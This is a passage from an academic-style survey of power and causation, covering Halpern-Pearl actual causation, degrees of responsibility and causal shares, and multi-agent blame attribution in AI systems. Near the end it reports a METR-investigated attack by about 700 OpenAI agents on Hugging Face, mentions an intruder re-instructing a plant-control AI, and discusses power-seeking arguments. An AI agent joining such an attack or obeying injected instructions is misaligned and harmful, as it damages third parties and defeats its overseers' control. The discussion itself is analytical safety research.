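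Menge (2018) replies in *The role of power in social explanation* that this argument would rule out too much. We say that a glass broke because it was fragile, or that someone got a shock because he touched something that conducts electricity, and these explanations seem reasonable. I think they work because they exclude alternatives. If identical pebbles hit two windows at the same speed and only one breaks, we learn from "it was fragile" that the difference lay in the glass. If the subordinate stays late when the manager asks but not when a colleague does, we learn from "he has power over her hours" that she would not have stayed for just anyone. Such explanations are empty only if we have no other evidence for the disposition, as when the broken window is our only reason for calling it fragile.

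Menge adds that even if dispositions cause nothing themselves, they have causal bases, such as the chemistry of opium or a manager's right to dismiss people. Social scientists who say that power explains something may be referring to the power's base. In *Dispositions and Powers*, Friend and Kimpton-Nye (2023) use "disposition" for the uncontroversial fact that a thing would behave in a certain way, and "power" for a further property that some philosophers propose in order to explain that behaviour. In their terms, a manager's power over his subordinate is a disposition.

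The overtime example shows what we can explain without knowing the base of the manager's power. When a new contract made the subordinate work three-quarters of the hours he requested instead of half, her total in a backlog week rose by an hour. The change in her response explains that hour, whether the contract changed it through better pay or through fear of dismissal. But to know whether the manager will keep this ability when another firm offers her a job, we have to know which it was.

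An ability can also explain events when nobody uses it, as Friedrich's law of anticipated reactions suggests. Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, describes a capitalist who would move his giant corporation abroad if the government raised corporate taxes. The government knows this from the incentives that such firms face, so it keeps taxes low even though he does nothing. The immediate cause is the government's belief, and a false belief would have the same effect for a while. But his actual ability to move helps explain why governments keep believing that firms like his can leave.

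### What would a general theory need?

Morriss's other argument does not depend on how we think about dispositions. A person may be able to lift 50 pounds, read, speak German and get other people to do things. The bases of these abilities have almost nothing in common, so Morriss saw no prospect of saying anything informative about all of them.

Social scientists mostly study a narrower group, the abilities that people have because of their position in society. Bertrand Russell thought power was as fundamental here as energy is in physics. Menge asks whether even these abilities have enough in common to support explanations across many situations. He reads a dispute between Dahl and Lukes as partly about this question. Dahl held that influence over one kind of decision is no evidence of influence over another, while Lukes thought the first gives at least some reason to expect the other. If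 a boss can make her staff work late, Dahl would want separate evidence before concluding that she can also tell them how to vote.

Menge argues that Lukes is right only if power is a stable causal capacity, an idea he takes from the philosopher Nancy Cartwright. In her example, aspirin has the capacity to relieve headaches because it tends to do so in a wide range of people and circumstances, and it contributes something even when another factor is making the headache worse. A capacity differs from a regular pattern of behaviour. A teacher may have the capacity to direct a class even though one unruly class ignores her, and employees may do what their boss says every day for reasons unrelated to the boss.

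### The well-liked boss

Menge imagines a boss whose employees work overtime because they fear she will fire them. She can fire them only because the personnel department would stop their pay, the security guards would keep them out of the building and the IT department would close their accounts. These colleagues would cooperate because everybody likes her and cannot bear to see her sad.

The boss does have power over her employees, and it explains why they stayed late on Friday. But she would lose it if she became less lovable, or if the law prohibited compulsory overtime. Nor does it explain why people in other companies work unpaid overtime for bosses whom nobody likes. To explain that, we need a basis for power that does not depend on such local circumstances. Menge considers three candidates.

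One possible basis is force. A threat to fire someone cannot be the basis, because it presupposes that the boss can fire people, which is what we were trying to explain. Physical force can explain some cases, since a robber with a loaded gun can get a wallet without anyone else's help. But if she makes her victim sign over his house, the signature gives her the house only if officials and neighbours treat her as its owner. The boss could keep her staff in the office tonight by threatening them with a gun, but she could not run the company that way for long. Thomas Hobbes argued that people without a government are too equal in strength for anyone to keep power over the others by force. Even his sovereign has lasting power only because many people obey and support him.

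Another candidate is resources. If the boss controls the money that her staff need, they have a reason to do what she says. But which resources give someone power depends on the aim. Baldwin pointed out that a country needs different resources to deter a nuclear attack than to influence another country's trade policy. Having a resource also depends on other people. The boss controls the payroll only while the bank and the accounts department follow her instructions and nobody else can spend the money. Morriss thought it was a mistake to reduce power to the resources used in exercising it, and called this the "vehicle fallacy". Keith Dowding denies that this must be a fallacy, and Menge treats him as a defender of the resource approach.

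The last candidate is collective acceptance, which comes closest to the original story. Perhaps the boss has power because her colleagues accept her decisions. We then need to know why they would keep accepting them if circumstances changed. Lukes has argued that powerful people can lead others to believe that an unequal arrangement is natural or in their own interest. But someone has to keep spreading these beliefs, and must already have the position or resources to do it.

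Accepting the boss's authority might instead be rational. Menge imagines that the boss runs a cooperative whose members have authorised her to assign their daily work. They carry out assignments that they think unwise, much as Simon's subordinate accepts authority. But they might stop if they no longer cared about the company or found better jobs elsewhere. Each might also prefer to leave enforcing the rules to the others, and the arrangement benefits its members only if nearly everyone takes part. So this boss's power is more respectable than the well-liked boss's, but it still depends on conditions that may not hold in another company.

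### Is stability too much to ask?

Menge does not claim to have proved that a general theory is impossible. Some combination of force, resources and acceptance might be more stable than any of them alone, but he thinks somebody would have to show this. He expects more from "mid-range" theories about a particular kind of society, such as a theory of what force can do in mostly peaceful democracies. Elsewhere, he thinks, "power" is a convenient summary of whatever local arrangement lets one person affect another.

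The philosopher Thomas Wartenberg's account, which Menge contrasts with the idea of power as a stable capacity, suggests why such arrangements are fragile. On this account, other people have to keep recreating the boss's power through their cooperation, and they are always responding to her and to one another. If she demands too many Saturdays, her staff may lose interest and get less done, and her own superiors may then demote her.

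I think Menge's standard is too strict in one respect. He calls it viciously circular to explain the boss's power by the abilities of the personnel department, because those are also social abilities. This is a problem for anyone who wants to explain all social power in terms of something else. But we can say, without circularity, that the boss can fire people this year because the personnel department follows her instructions, and then explain separately how the department came to do so. Menge accepts that such theories are useful for other purposes.

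A general term can also be useful when it covers many mechanisms. Petrol and electric engines work differently, but their horsepower helps us predict which car will climb a hill faster with the same load. This works because work has a common unit, and because an engine that does well on one hill usually does well on the next. Social power has no such unit, as Dahl recognised, and success on one issue may not carry over to another. So whether a general measure is useful is partly an empirical question, and the answer may differ between schools, armies and legislatures.

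Some writers explained the American defeat in Vietnam by saying that the United States had enough power to win but failed to use it. The same excuse made March's force activation model hard to test. Baldwin called this "the paradox of unrealised power", and wanted analysts to specify the issue and what each side valued before they counted anything as a source of power. The political scientist Robert Keohane objected that if every issue had its own framework, no generalisations would be possible. A useful theory has to specify enough of the context that it could be proved wrong, but not so much that it applies to only one war.

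### The sentry and the intruder

Other critics objected to the kind of cause political scientists had in mind. In "Power, Causation and Explanation" (1975), the political theorist Terence Ball attacked mechanical models of power over others, in which one person's behaviour produces another's much as one body pushes another. He traced this way of thinking to Hobbes.

In an example Abizadeh borrows from Ball, an aspiring leader orders her would-be subjects to march, and they loudly refuse. Her order caused their refusal, so Simon's formula implies that she has power over them, even though she failed to get her way. Ball did not reject the link between power and causation. He seems to have thought that exercising power requires an intentional, causally effective action, which would exclude the leader's failure.

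Abizadeh proposes a somewhat different condition, that the outcome must be welcome to the person with power. A man who attracts a thief by taking out his wallet to give to a beggar helps to cause the robbery but does not exercise power. An undercover police officer who displays his wallet to trap the same thief does exercise power. Both conditions narrow Simon's definition but keep its causal claim.

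Stefano Guzzini, a scholar of international relations, goes further and argues that power cannot be an "efficient" cause, meaning one that brings about its effect, or makes it more probable, under conditions known in advance. He uses an example from Bachrach and Baratz, in which a sentry points his gun at an unarmed intruder and orders him to halt. If the intruder halts, he may have been afraid of the gun, or he may be a soldier who obeys sentries out of duty and would have halted without it. If the intruder walks on and the sentry shoots him, he may have come there to die, in which case he got the sentry to do what he wanted.

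So behaviour alone does not show who had power. We also have to know what the two men valued and how they understood the situation, which Guzzini thinks we can often find out only afterwards. He would therefore keep a looser idea of causation, in which social mechanisms are dispositions that circumstances may or may not trigger. Such mechanisms can explain an outcome even if no one could have used them to predict it.

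He applied this idea to the revival of geopolitical thinking after the Cold War, which he found in Estonia, Italy, Russia and Turkey but not in Germany or the Czech Republic. His proposed mechanism starts when a country's view of its own role no longer fits its circumstances or how others see it. Its leaders may deny the mismatch, try to persuade other countries, try to change the international order, or revise their own view of the country's role. Geopolitical ideas are attractive at such times because they seem to base that role on fixed facts of geography.

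Guzzini is right that behaviour is not enough, but an interventionist can accept this. If the intruder sees that the gun is empty, the frightened man will walk on but the dutiful soldier will still halt. The two cases look the same from outside but have different causes, and a causal model can include the intruder's beliefs as variables. Simon's definition also doesn't require us to know the conditions in advance. The looser notion of a mechanism has its own weakness, because a mechanism that could have led to any of four responses does not explain why one of them occurred. We would also need evidence about what favoured that response in the particular country.

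*On Power* (2017) puts the narrow idea of cause in a longer history. It describes how metaphors of weight and balance from the Scientific Revolution entered talk about "the great powers", and how an older, Aristotelian link between cause and purpose was lost. The sentry example suggests why purpose still matters, although a person's purposes can be among the causes of what happens.

### Does causal explanation miss politics?

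Parietti thinks the trouble lies in causal explanation rather than in the concept of power, and that any attempt to reduce the study of politics to causal explanation is "doomed to miss its object altogether".

Parietti begins by arguing that Dahl's definition of power is circular. Dahl said that A has power over B to the extent that A *can* get B to do something, but "can" just means "has the power to". Replacing "power" with "ability" or "capacity" does not help, because we cannot explain those words without saying what someone can do. Parietti concludes that we should stop looking for a thing called power and ask what kind of concept power is. He draws on the philosopher Hannah Arendt to answer that it is the concept of possibility, as opposed to necessity, applied to people who act.

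On this view, a person has power only if she has real alternatives and knows it. Someone can therefore dominate others while having very little power. Parietti's extreme case is a totalitarian ruler who terrorises his subjects but would lose his position if he departed from the official ideology. He also mentions the earl in Mervyn Peake's *Gormenghast*, who heads a castle run by such strict ritual that he is as powerless as everyone else. Parietti argues that much of social science explains society as a set of necessary processes, and so leaves no room for power.

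The charge of circularity has some force. We can use the overtime equation to predict what the subordinate will do if the manager requests four hours. But to conclude that he has power over her, we also have to assume that he can make the request.

But the attack on causal explanation does not follow. A causal model can allow that things could have gone differently. It can describe what would follow from each of several requests, which is what a manager choosing between them needs to know. People also seem able to have power without knowing it. If a manager has forgotten that he is entitled to cancel holidays, but his staff remember and don't realise that he has forgotten, they will be just as careful not to annoy him. Parietti could call this domination without power, but then the staff have as much reason to worry about domination as about power.

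### Whom to bribe, blame or restrain

Morriss thought the concept of power explained little, but he did not want to abolish it. Hayward and Lukes report that he asked what we need the concept for and found three uses. In practical contexts, we want to know what we and other people are able to do. Brian Barry's example was that the CIA needs to know whom to bribe. In moral contexts, we want to know whom to hold responsible. In evaluative contexts, we judge a society by how far it protects people from the power of others and gives them the power to meet their own needs.

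Suppose an inspector has the authority to close a factory. She has never used it, and the factory's owner has never thought about her. A historian explaining last year's output would probably not mention her. But a competitor who wanted the factory closed would have good reason to bribe her. Neighbours made ill by its fumes could blame her for not closing it only if she had been able to. A critic of the law might object that no official should be able to close a business without an appeal. The competitor, the neighbours and the critic all need to know what would happen if she gave the order, which is a causal question even though she has never given it.

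They may need slightly different answers. Morriss distinguished ability from "ableness", which is roughly what someone can do in her actual circumstances. In Parietti's example, a guitarist without a guitar still knows how to play but can't annoy anyone with his music. Similarly, if the inspector's office is closed all summer, he can't help a competitor in a hurry, who then has reason to bribe someone else.

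To prevent a harm, we may also need to stop someone other than the person who causes it. Abizadeh describes two assassins who want the same man dead. One intends to kill him by three in the morning. The other watches in secret and will shoot only if the first has failed by then. The first assassin succeeds, so his shot, not the second assassin's gun, explains the death. But if the bodyguards had stopped only the first assassin, their client would still have died. Abizadeh argues that the second assassin exercised power without causing the death, because he made sure that it would happen. Even if that is an odd use of "exercise", the bodyguards needed to know about him.

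When we evaluate a law or institution, we may have to count a power that its holder hates having. John Stuart Mill deplored the power that Victorian law gave him over his wife. The objection to the law was that he could use this power, even if he never did. If he never used it, a study of his behaviour might find no sign of it, but he still could not free her from it unless the law changed.

Lukes adds a political use to Morriss's list. When we hold officials politically accountable, he says, we look back at what they did and forward to what they could change. His example is the lack of decent housing for poor and racially oppressed people in older American cities. Landlords who discriminate have power over would-be tenants, but so do honest officials who could make a difference and do nothing, perhaps because they don't see a problem. Lukes would speak of structure instead of power where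 the shortage comes only from the uncoordinated choices of many renters, buyers and lenders, none of whom could have controlled the result.

Hayward thinks this restriction puts moral blame ahead of evaluation. The rules and habits that shape a housing market are social in origin, and people can often change them even when no individual is responsible for the outcome. If students of power look only for culprits, they may overlook serious and unequal limits on freedom that could be remedied. She and Lukes still disagree about whether to call such limits power, but they agree that people can share political responsibility for an outcome to which many of them contributed, even if none was at fault.

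## How is an outcome credited to one agent when many contributed?

If Mr B beats Mr G by 11 votes to 0, it is hard to say which voters caused his victory. Lawyers often use a "but-for" test, under which an act caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. If any one voter had switched sides, Mr B would still have won by 10 votes to 1, so by this test no single voter caused his victory. If he had won by 6 to 5, each of his six voters would have caused it, because any one of them could have reversed the result by switching.

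The test also fails when one cause produces the effect before another can. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and both aim perfectly. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters the bottle. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it a moment later. So Suzy's throw fails the but-for test, even though her rock broke the bottle.

Both cases concern actual causes, the events that caused a particular outcome on a particular occasion. Simon's equations describe how a subordinate's hours generally respond to a manager's requests, but we need a further definition to say who brought about one result when several people's acts would have been enough.

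### A but-for test in changed circumstances

In 2001 the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition that keeps the but-for test but lets us apply it in circumstances that differ from the real ones. Chockler and Halpern set it out in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). To decide whether an act caused an outcome, we go through four steps:

1. Check that the act and the outcome both happened.
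2. Find a contingency, meaning a setting of some other variables, under which the outcome would not have happened without the act.
3. Check that under the same contingency the outcome does happen with the act, even if we put any of the remaining variables back to their actual values.
4. Remove anything the cause doesn't need. Otherwise "Suzy threw and sneezed" would be a cause of the broken bottle.

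In symbols, the second and third steps are

$$[X \leftarrow x',\, W \leftarrow w']\;\neg\varphi \qquad\qquad [X \leftarrow x,\, W \leftarrow w',\, Z' \leftarrow z^*]\;\varphi$$

Each arrow stands for an intervention. The act is *X* = *x*, the alternative is *X* = *x*′, and φ is the outcome (¬φ means it doesn't happen). The contingency sets the variables *W* to *w*′, and *Z*′ is any group of the remaining variables, with *z*\* as their actual values.

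If five of the other voters had switched to Mr G, Mr B would have won 6–5 with the first voter's support and lost 6–5 without it. Her vote is therefore an actual cause of his 11–0 victory, and by the same reasoning so are the other ten.

The bottle needs more care. If our only equation says that the bottle shatters when either child throws, the contingency in which Billy doesn't throw makes Suzy's throw a cause, but the contingency in which Suzy doesn't throw makes Billy's throw a cause too. This model leaves out the reason we pick Suzy, which is that her rock hit. So let *ST* and *BT* stand for Suzy and Billy throwing, *SH* and *BH* for their rocks hitting the bottle, and *BS* for the bottle shattering:

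$$SH = ST \qquad BH = BT \text{ and not } SH \qquad BS = SH \text{ or } BH$$

Suzy's throw still passes, but Billy's now fails the third step. When we suppose that Suzy doesn't throw, we have to reset *BH* to its actual value, meaning Billy's rock did not hit. The bottle then survives even though Billy threw.

Halpern and Pearl tightened the third step in 2005 because of cases like this one. One man loads a second man's gun, the second man doesn't shoot, and a third man shoots a prisoner dead. The 2001 version counted loading the unused gun as a cause of the death, because the death would have depended on it if the second man had shot and the third hadn't.

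*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern 2015) changes the second step instead. We may now hold other variables fixed only at their actual values, which makes the third step unnecessary. Suzy's throw is a cause because the bottle survives if we remove her throw while holding fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit. Nothing we can hold fixed makes Billy's throw a cause. In the 11–0 vote, no single vote is a cause any longer, because we may not switch the other votes to make it matter. Any six votes together are a cause, and each vote is part of such a cause.

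The 2015 revision removes some strange results. Suppose a candidate wins by 17 votes to 2. On the older versions, the two people who voted against her did not cause her victory, but they would count as causes if there were also a third candidate for whom nobody voted. This is because eight of her supporters might have switched to him, and one of the two could then have produced a tie by joining them. On the 2015 version, the two voters are not causes in either case.

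### Counting the changes

On the 2001 version, every majority voter is a cause of the victory, whether the result is 6 to 5 or 11 to 0. To distinguish a narrow win from a landslide, Chockler and Halpern define a degree of responsibility,

$$\text{degree of responsibility} = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

where *k* is the smallest number of other changes that makes the outcome depend on the agent. An agent whose act was not a cause scores 0. At 11 to 0, five other voters have to switch before one vote matters, so *k* = 5 and each voter scores 1/6. At 6 to 5, *k* = 0 and each of the six majority voters scores 1, while the five who voted for Mr G score 0.

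The scores are not shares of the outcome, because they don't have to add up to 1. The scores of the six voters in the close election total 6, and those of the eleven in the landslide total 11/6. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. Criticality is the useful quantity for engineers. If a component scores 1 for keeping a system running, its failure alone stops the system. If three components can each keep the system running alone, each scores 1/3, and the system survives the failure of any two.

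Responsibility in this sense takes no account of what the agent knew. To include it, Chockler and Halpern define a degree of blame, which is the responsibility an agent should expect to have, averaged over the situations the agent thinks possible:

$$\text{degree of blame} = \sum_{s} P(s) \times \text{degree of responsibility in } s$$

Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one rifle holds a live bullet, and none of the marksmen knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. All ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

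We also have to decide whose knowledge to use, and when. If a doctor prescribes a drug without knowing that it kills people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies, the doctor's responsibility is 1 and his blame is 0. The family's lawyer might argue that any doctor ought to have known, and calculate the blame from what the doctor should have believed.

In another of their examples, the harm attributed to someone depends on when it is calculated. Joe sprays his corn, which raises his neighbour Glenn's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%, and a cold costs Glenn $300. Before we know whether Glenn will catch a cold, the expected harm from spraying is $30. Of every 100 people in Glenn's position, 30 would catch a cold after the spraying, and 20 of those would have caught one anyway. Once Glenn has caught a cold, Joe's degree of blame is therefore 1/3, which amounts to $100 of the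 $300 cost.

### Dividing the cause into shares

Chockler and Halpern saw that their measure gives the same score to the only voter in a 1–0 election as to a majority voter in a 100–99 election, although the second voter could fairly complain that she wasn't the only one responsible. In *Degrees of Causation* (2009), the philosophers Braham and van Hees offer a measure that gives the two voters different scores.

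They start from the NESS test, which is close to Mackie's idea of a cause. An act is a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions that actually held. Suppose that three walkers lift a tree trunk off an injured jogger, and that any two of them could have done it. Nobody was necessary, but each was necessary to two of the three sufficient pairs. Braham and van Hees count, for each person *i*, the number *C*<sub>i</sub> of sufficient sets of actual acts in which that person's act was necessary, and divide by the total:

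$$\text{share}_i = \frac{C_i}{\sum_j C_j}$$

| Result of the vote | Degree of responsibility of each majority voter | Share of the cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 to 5 | 1 | 1/6 |
| 100 to 99 | 1 | 1/100 |
| 11 to 0 | 1/6 | 1/11 |
| 1001 to 0 | 1/501 | 1/1001 |

The measures also differ when people have unequal votes. In one of Braham and van Hees's examples, a committee of five adopts a proposal if the first member votes for it or if at least three of the other four do. Suppose all five vote for it. The first member's vote is necessary to 11 of the sets of votes that are sufficient for adoption, namely those made up of her vote with none, one or two of the others. Each other member's vote is necessary to three. Dividing each count by the total of 23 gives her a share of 11/23 and each of the others 3/23. By Chockler and Halpern's measure all five score 1/3, because two other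 votes have to change before any member's vote is decisive. Equal scores are hard to accept as a measure of contribution, since the first member could have passed the proposal alone.

Braham and van Hees prove that their causal shares equal the scaled Penrose–Banzhaf index of voting power if we treat each act that somebody performed as a player and each sufficient set as a winning coalition. In Riker's committee with 50, 49 and 1 votes, the index is 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. The causal shares are the same if all three members vote yes. But if only the members with 50 and 49 votes vote yes, each has a causal share of 1/2 and the third member has none. The power index doesn't change, because it counts every way the committee could have voted.

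Not everyone accepts that causation comes in degrees. Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025) examine this claim in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, using their own five-author article as the example.

### Whose model, and what is normal?

The answers depend on the model. In the simple model of the bottle, Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1/2. In the detailed one it is 1, because Billy's rock didn't hit and we don't have to change anything to make her throw matter. It falls back to 1/2 if we rule out situations in which Billy, who never misses, throws alone and misses.

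Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, regards this dependence as a virtue. He says people who disagree about a cause should argue about which model better describes the world, as lawyers already do. This is a good reply when the disagreement is about facts, but a weaker one when it is about which possibilities to include.

In one of Halpern's examples, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant in a river, company B dumps 60, and 80 are enough to kill the fish. Under the 2001 and 2005 versions of the Halpern-Pearl definition, B is a cause of the deaths if A could have dumped 50 kilograms instead, but not if A could only have dumped 100 or nothing, so the verdict on B depends on an option A never took. Under the 2015 version, A alone is the cause in both cases, but Halpern notes that the law would usually count B as a contributor.

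Judgements of what is normal create another difficulty. An assassin decides not to poison a man's coffee, and a bodyguard, unaware of this, puts in an antidote. The 2001 and 2005 definitions make the antidote a cause of the man's survival, because it would have saved him if there had been poison. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, concluded that structural equations are not enough and added a theory of defaults, or what normally happens. In later work with Christopher Hitchcock, he excluded contingencies less normal than what actually happened.

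The 2015 version makes the antidote only part of a joint cause, even without excluding abnormal contingencies, but it needs that exclusion in a variant of the case. Suppose the assassin poisons the coffee only because he has seen the bodyguard add the antidote, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. If we hold the poison fixed and remove the antidote, the man dies, so under all three versions, the bodyguard gets credit for saving him from a danger the bodyguard caused. Halpern would exclude this contingency as abnormal, because the assassin would not have poisoned the coffee without the antidote.

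That seems right for the assassin, but "normal" is a risky standard for judging power. In the racist society where nobody will teach Samantha to read, a school that admitted her would be highly abnormal. If "normal" means usual, the rule excludes the contingency that shows the school's refusal to be a cause of her illiteracy. If it means proper, the rule allows that contingency, but the finding about cause then depends partly on a moral judgement.

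There is no agreed definition to settle such cases. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) compares twelve new definitions and recommends one. The Halpern–Pearl definitions normally assume a model without feedback, so a manager and subordinate who respond to each other must be modeled as a series of acts at specific times.

Finally, responsibility shrinks as groups grow. Each voter in a 1001–0 election has a degree of responsibility of 1/501, although each did the same thing as the only voter in a 1–0 election. American courts often don't reason this way in tort cases. If Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit a $100 bottle together and either rock alone would have broken it, each person has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, but the owner may be able to recover the whole $100 from Suzy if Billy has no money. Braham and van Hees likewise accept that a person with a small share of the cause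 may bear full responsibility.

### Groups of artificial agents

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, study groups of agents that act over several steps while each sees only part of the situation. In their equations, an agent's action depends on the information it had when it chose. They argue that the usual definitions of actual causality neglect this dependence, for example when we hold the assassin's poison fixed although he would not have used it. They also describe cases where appeals to normality don't help, and propose a definition that takes account of the agents' information.

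The researchers tested the definitions on simulated games of Goofspiel, a card game, including a version in which the agents took 12 actions in total. In most of these games, Halpern's 2015 definition gave results for at least two actions that violated one of the conditions the researchers think a definition should satisfy. The simple but-for test did so for at least three. Correcting these violations changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by as much as 50% to 112% in total, depending on the method used to assign responsibility. The choice of definition therefore matters a lot in this game, although the researchers chose the conditions themselves.

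Under their methods, an agent also cannot lower its responsibility score by increasing the number of its own actions that would have to change to prevent the outcome. Suppose an agent sends the same harmful instruction five times when once would have been enough. If we score each message separately, each gets 1/5, so the agent looks less responsible because it repeated itself.

When outcomes depend partly on chance, the record of what happened may not show whether an agent's choice caused a failure. Suppose an agent can choose between two actions, each of which succeeds half the time, and the one it chooses fails. The other would also have failed if the two actions always succeed or fail together, but it would have succeeded if each succeeds exactly when the other fails. Both models fit any record of successes and failures, but the agent's choice caused the failure only in the second. Triantafyllou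 and colleagues deal with this by assuming a particular class of models that excludes some implausible counterfactuals. Finding the causes can also take a lot of computation, and *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) uses a tree search to find them.

Developers face similar questions when a team of language-model agents fails at a task. *CausalFlow* (2026) describes a method that replaces one step of a failed run, reruns all the later steps and checks whether the run now succeeds. A step scores 1 if at least one proposed replacement turns failure into success. This is a but-for test, and redundancy can defeat it, as in the 11–0 vote. If one agent picks the wrong date for a trip and another picks the wrong city, correcting either step alone still leaves a useless booking. Both steps then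 score 0, unless the rerun happens to correct the other mistake.

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) handles such interactions better. It reruns a step with the same agent and measures how the probability of each outcome changes. For mistakes that interact, it estimates Shapley values, which average each step's contribution over different orders, much as the Shapley–Shubik index does for votes. Each of the two booking mistakes would get 1/2. The researchers tested the method on synthetic failures with known causes, which are easier to explain than failures in ordinary use. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) describes another framework that uses Shapley values to find the responsible agent and a separate causal method to find the critical step.

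Some methods don't rerun the task. In *Who Broke the System?* (2026), a language model reads the log and identifies the agent and the earliest step whose correction it predicts would have made the task succeed. This takes less computation than a rerun, but the prediction isn't tested, and the paper notes that even human annotators often disagree about such failures. The method in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) traces an error back to the earlier steps that led to it and ignores errors that the team later corrected.

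People don't necessarily assign responsibility by counting changes either. In an experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants read about an AI that told a person to make money, either by hacking bank accounts or with the method left open. The person then hacked the banks, and participants judged the human more causal and more blameworthy than the AI. If the person would not have done it without the instruction, both the instruction and the hacking have a degree of responsibility of 1, so the participants were responding to something the measure leaves out. Researchers can at least ask about cause and blame separately, as *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) does with questions about whom an outcome depended on, who was responsible and who should take the punishment.

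The shrinking scores matter in practice when AI agents act in large groups. In August 2026, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the AI research institute METR on an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. They found that about 700 agents took part, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

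Suppose any one of those agents could have carried out the attack alone. The attack would depend on a given agent only if the other 699 dropped out, so each would have a degree of responsibility of 1/700. If the attack had needed all 700, each would score 1. Yet an agent that can carry out an attack alone is more worrying than one that needs 699 others. The low score would measure how many substitutes the agent had, which makes the group more worrying without making the agent any less so. The score also depends on what we count as one agent. If we treat all 700 as a single system, it scores 1, because there would have been no attack without it.

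### What agents did and what they could do

These measures apply to a past event, so they can replace the concept of power only where we want to know who brought that event about. Billy had the ability to break the bottle, but he scores 0. The second assassin in Abizadeh's example also scores 0, even though the bodyguards still had to stop him.

An agent can also contribute without having power. Braham and van Hees describe a river in which one litre of a toxin is enough to kill the fish. One firm dumps two litres and another dumps half a litre. The smaller firm could neither have killed the fish alone nor saved them by stopping, but it has a fifth of the cause, because its half litre together with half a litre of the other firm's would have been enough. Morriss held that people can escape blame by showing that they lacked power. Braham and van Hees disagree, since otherwise the smaller firm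 would bear no responsibility.

Even for past events, we may need to know what people could have done. Suppose a junior officer orders soldiers to execute a prisoner, while a senior officer who could overrule him says nothing. The order and the silence have equal causal shares. Braham and van Hees consider the senior officer clearly more responsible because he had the authority to prevent the execution.

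They also describe a committee whose members have 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15 votes and need 51 to pass a proposal. The first three vote for a harmful one. The first two have 55 votes between them, and the third is not necessary to any sufficient set of votes, so her share of the cause is zero. If the fourth member had also voted yes, the first, third and fourth would have formed a sufficient set with 65 votes. The third member's votes would have been necessary to that set, so she would have had a share. She may deserve blame in both cases, since she voted for the same harmful proposal and only the fourth member's vote was different.

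Braham and van Hees leave open how to measure "what we can do". Bovens and Beisbart (2008), in *Measuring Influence for Dependent Voters*, provide one answer for votes. They base a person's voting power on the probability that the result would have been different if that person had voted differently, and they allow one person's vote to affect another's. Suppose three people decide by majority, the second always copies the first, and the first and third each vote yes half the time. Changing the first person's vote always changes the result, because the second follows. Changing only the second person's vote changes the result half the time, and changing the third person's never does. But if all three vote yes, Braham and van Hees's measure, which counts only the votes, gives each a third of the cause.

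## Does AI safety need a concept of power, or only measures of causal effect?

Two AI systems each monitor a chemical plant with three valves. The first can open or shut each valve, so it can choose among eight settings, while the second can only read the gauges. Today neither system touched a valve, so both logs show no effect on the plant.

A safety engineer would still want to know which system she was dealing with. She might need a concept of power to describe the difference, or only a causal model of the plant.

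### The case for causal analysis alone

A causal model already distinguishes the two systems. Valve 1 opens if someone makes the first system send the command "open valve 1", but nothing happens if someone makes the second send it. The model includes both of these facts, though a log of past events doesn't. Simon's equation for the subordinate's overtime likewise covered requests that the manager had never made.

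The engineer can also use the model to find out which valve releases gas, how many people live downwind and whether anyone could shut the valve in time. A count of options leaves all this out. A system that can turn a lamp any of eight colours has as many options as the first system at the plant. A system that can only switch a hospital's electricity on or off has two options, but it is far more dangerous than the one that controls the lamp.

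A number calculated from a causal model can't contain information that the model lacks, so anyone with the model and enough time to use it can predict at least as well without the number.

Talk of power can also encourage bad inferences. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) criticises the argument that AI systems will seek power because power would help them achieve almost any goal. Even if power would make a goal easier to achieve, an agent may not pursue it, because agents usually have several goals and may be unwilling to sacrifice the rest for one. An engineer who asks what a system would do if it could disable the alarm is less likely to infer that the system will seek power merely because power would be useful to it.

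### The case for a concept of power

The argument so far assumes that somebody has the causal model. An engineer can examine every setting of three valves, but 20 valves have more than a million. A general-purpose AI system with an email account, a bank account and a programming environment has more possible effects than anyone could list, and its developers don't know what users will ask it to do. They can still find out that it can spend money without approval. That is a statement about its power, and it doesn't require them to predict what the system will buy.

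Predictions of behaviour also go out of date when a system's instructions change. Suppose the engineer predicts from her tests that the first system will never open valve 1. If an intruder gives it new instructions, her prediction may fail, but the system will still be able to open the valve.

Thinking about power may also help an engineer find other ways an AI system could cause a forbidden effect. If she blocks the command that opens valve 1, the system may still be able to release the gas through some combination of the other two valves. She would have to discover every such route if she started from the forbidden effect, but she can instead start from what the system can control and remove its access to the valves. As Morriss pointed out, people ask about power to decide whom to restrain as well as to explain events.

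A defender of causal analysis can accept all of this and reply that a statement about power is just a summary of many possible effects. The disagreement is then about what the summary should include and whether it is useful.

### Three measures

The computer scientists Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced *empowerment* in 2005 to measure how much control or influence an agent has. As *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) presents their definition, it is

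$$\max_{p(a)} I(A;O)$$

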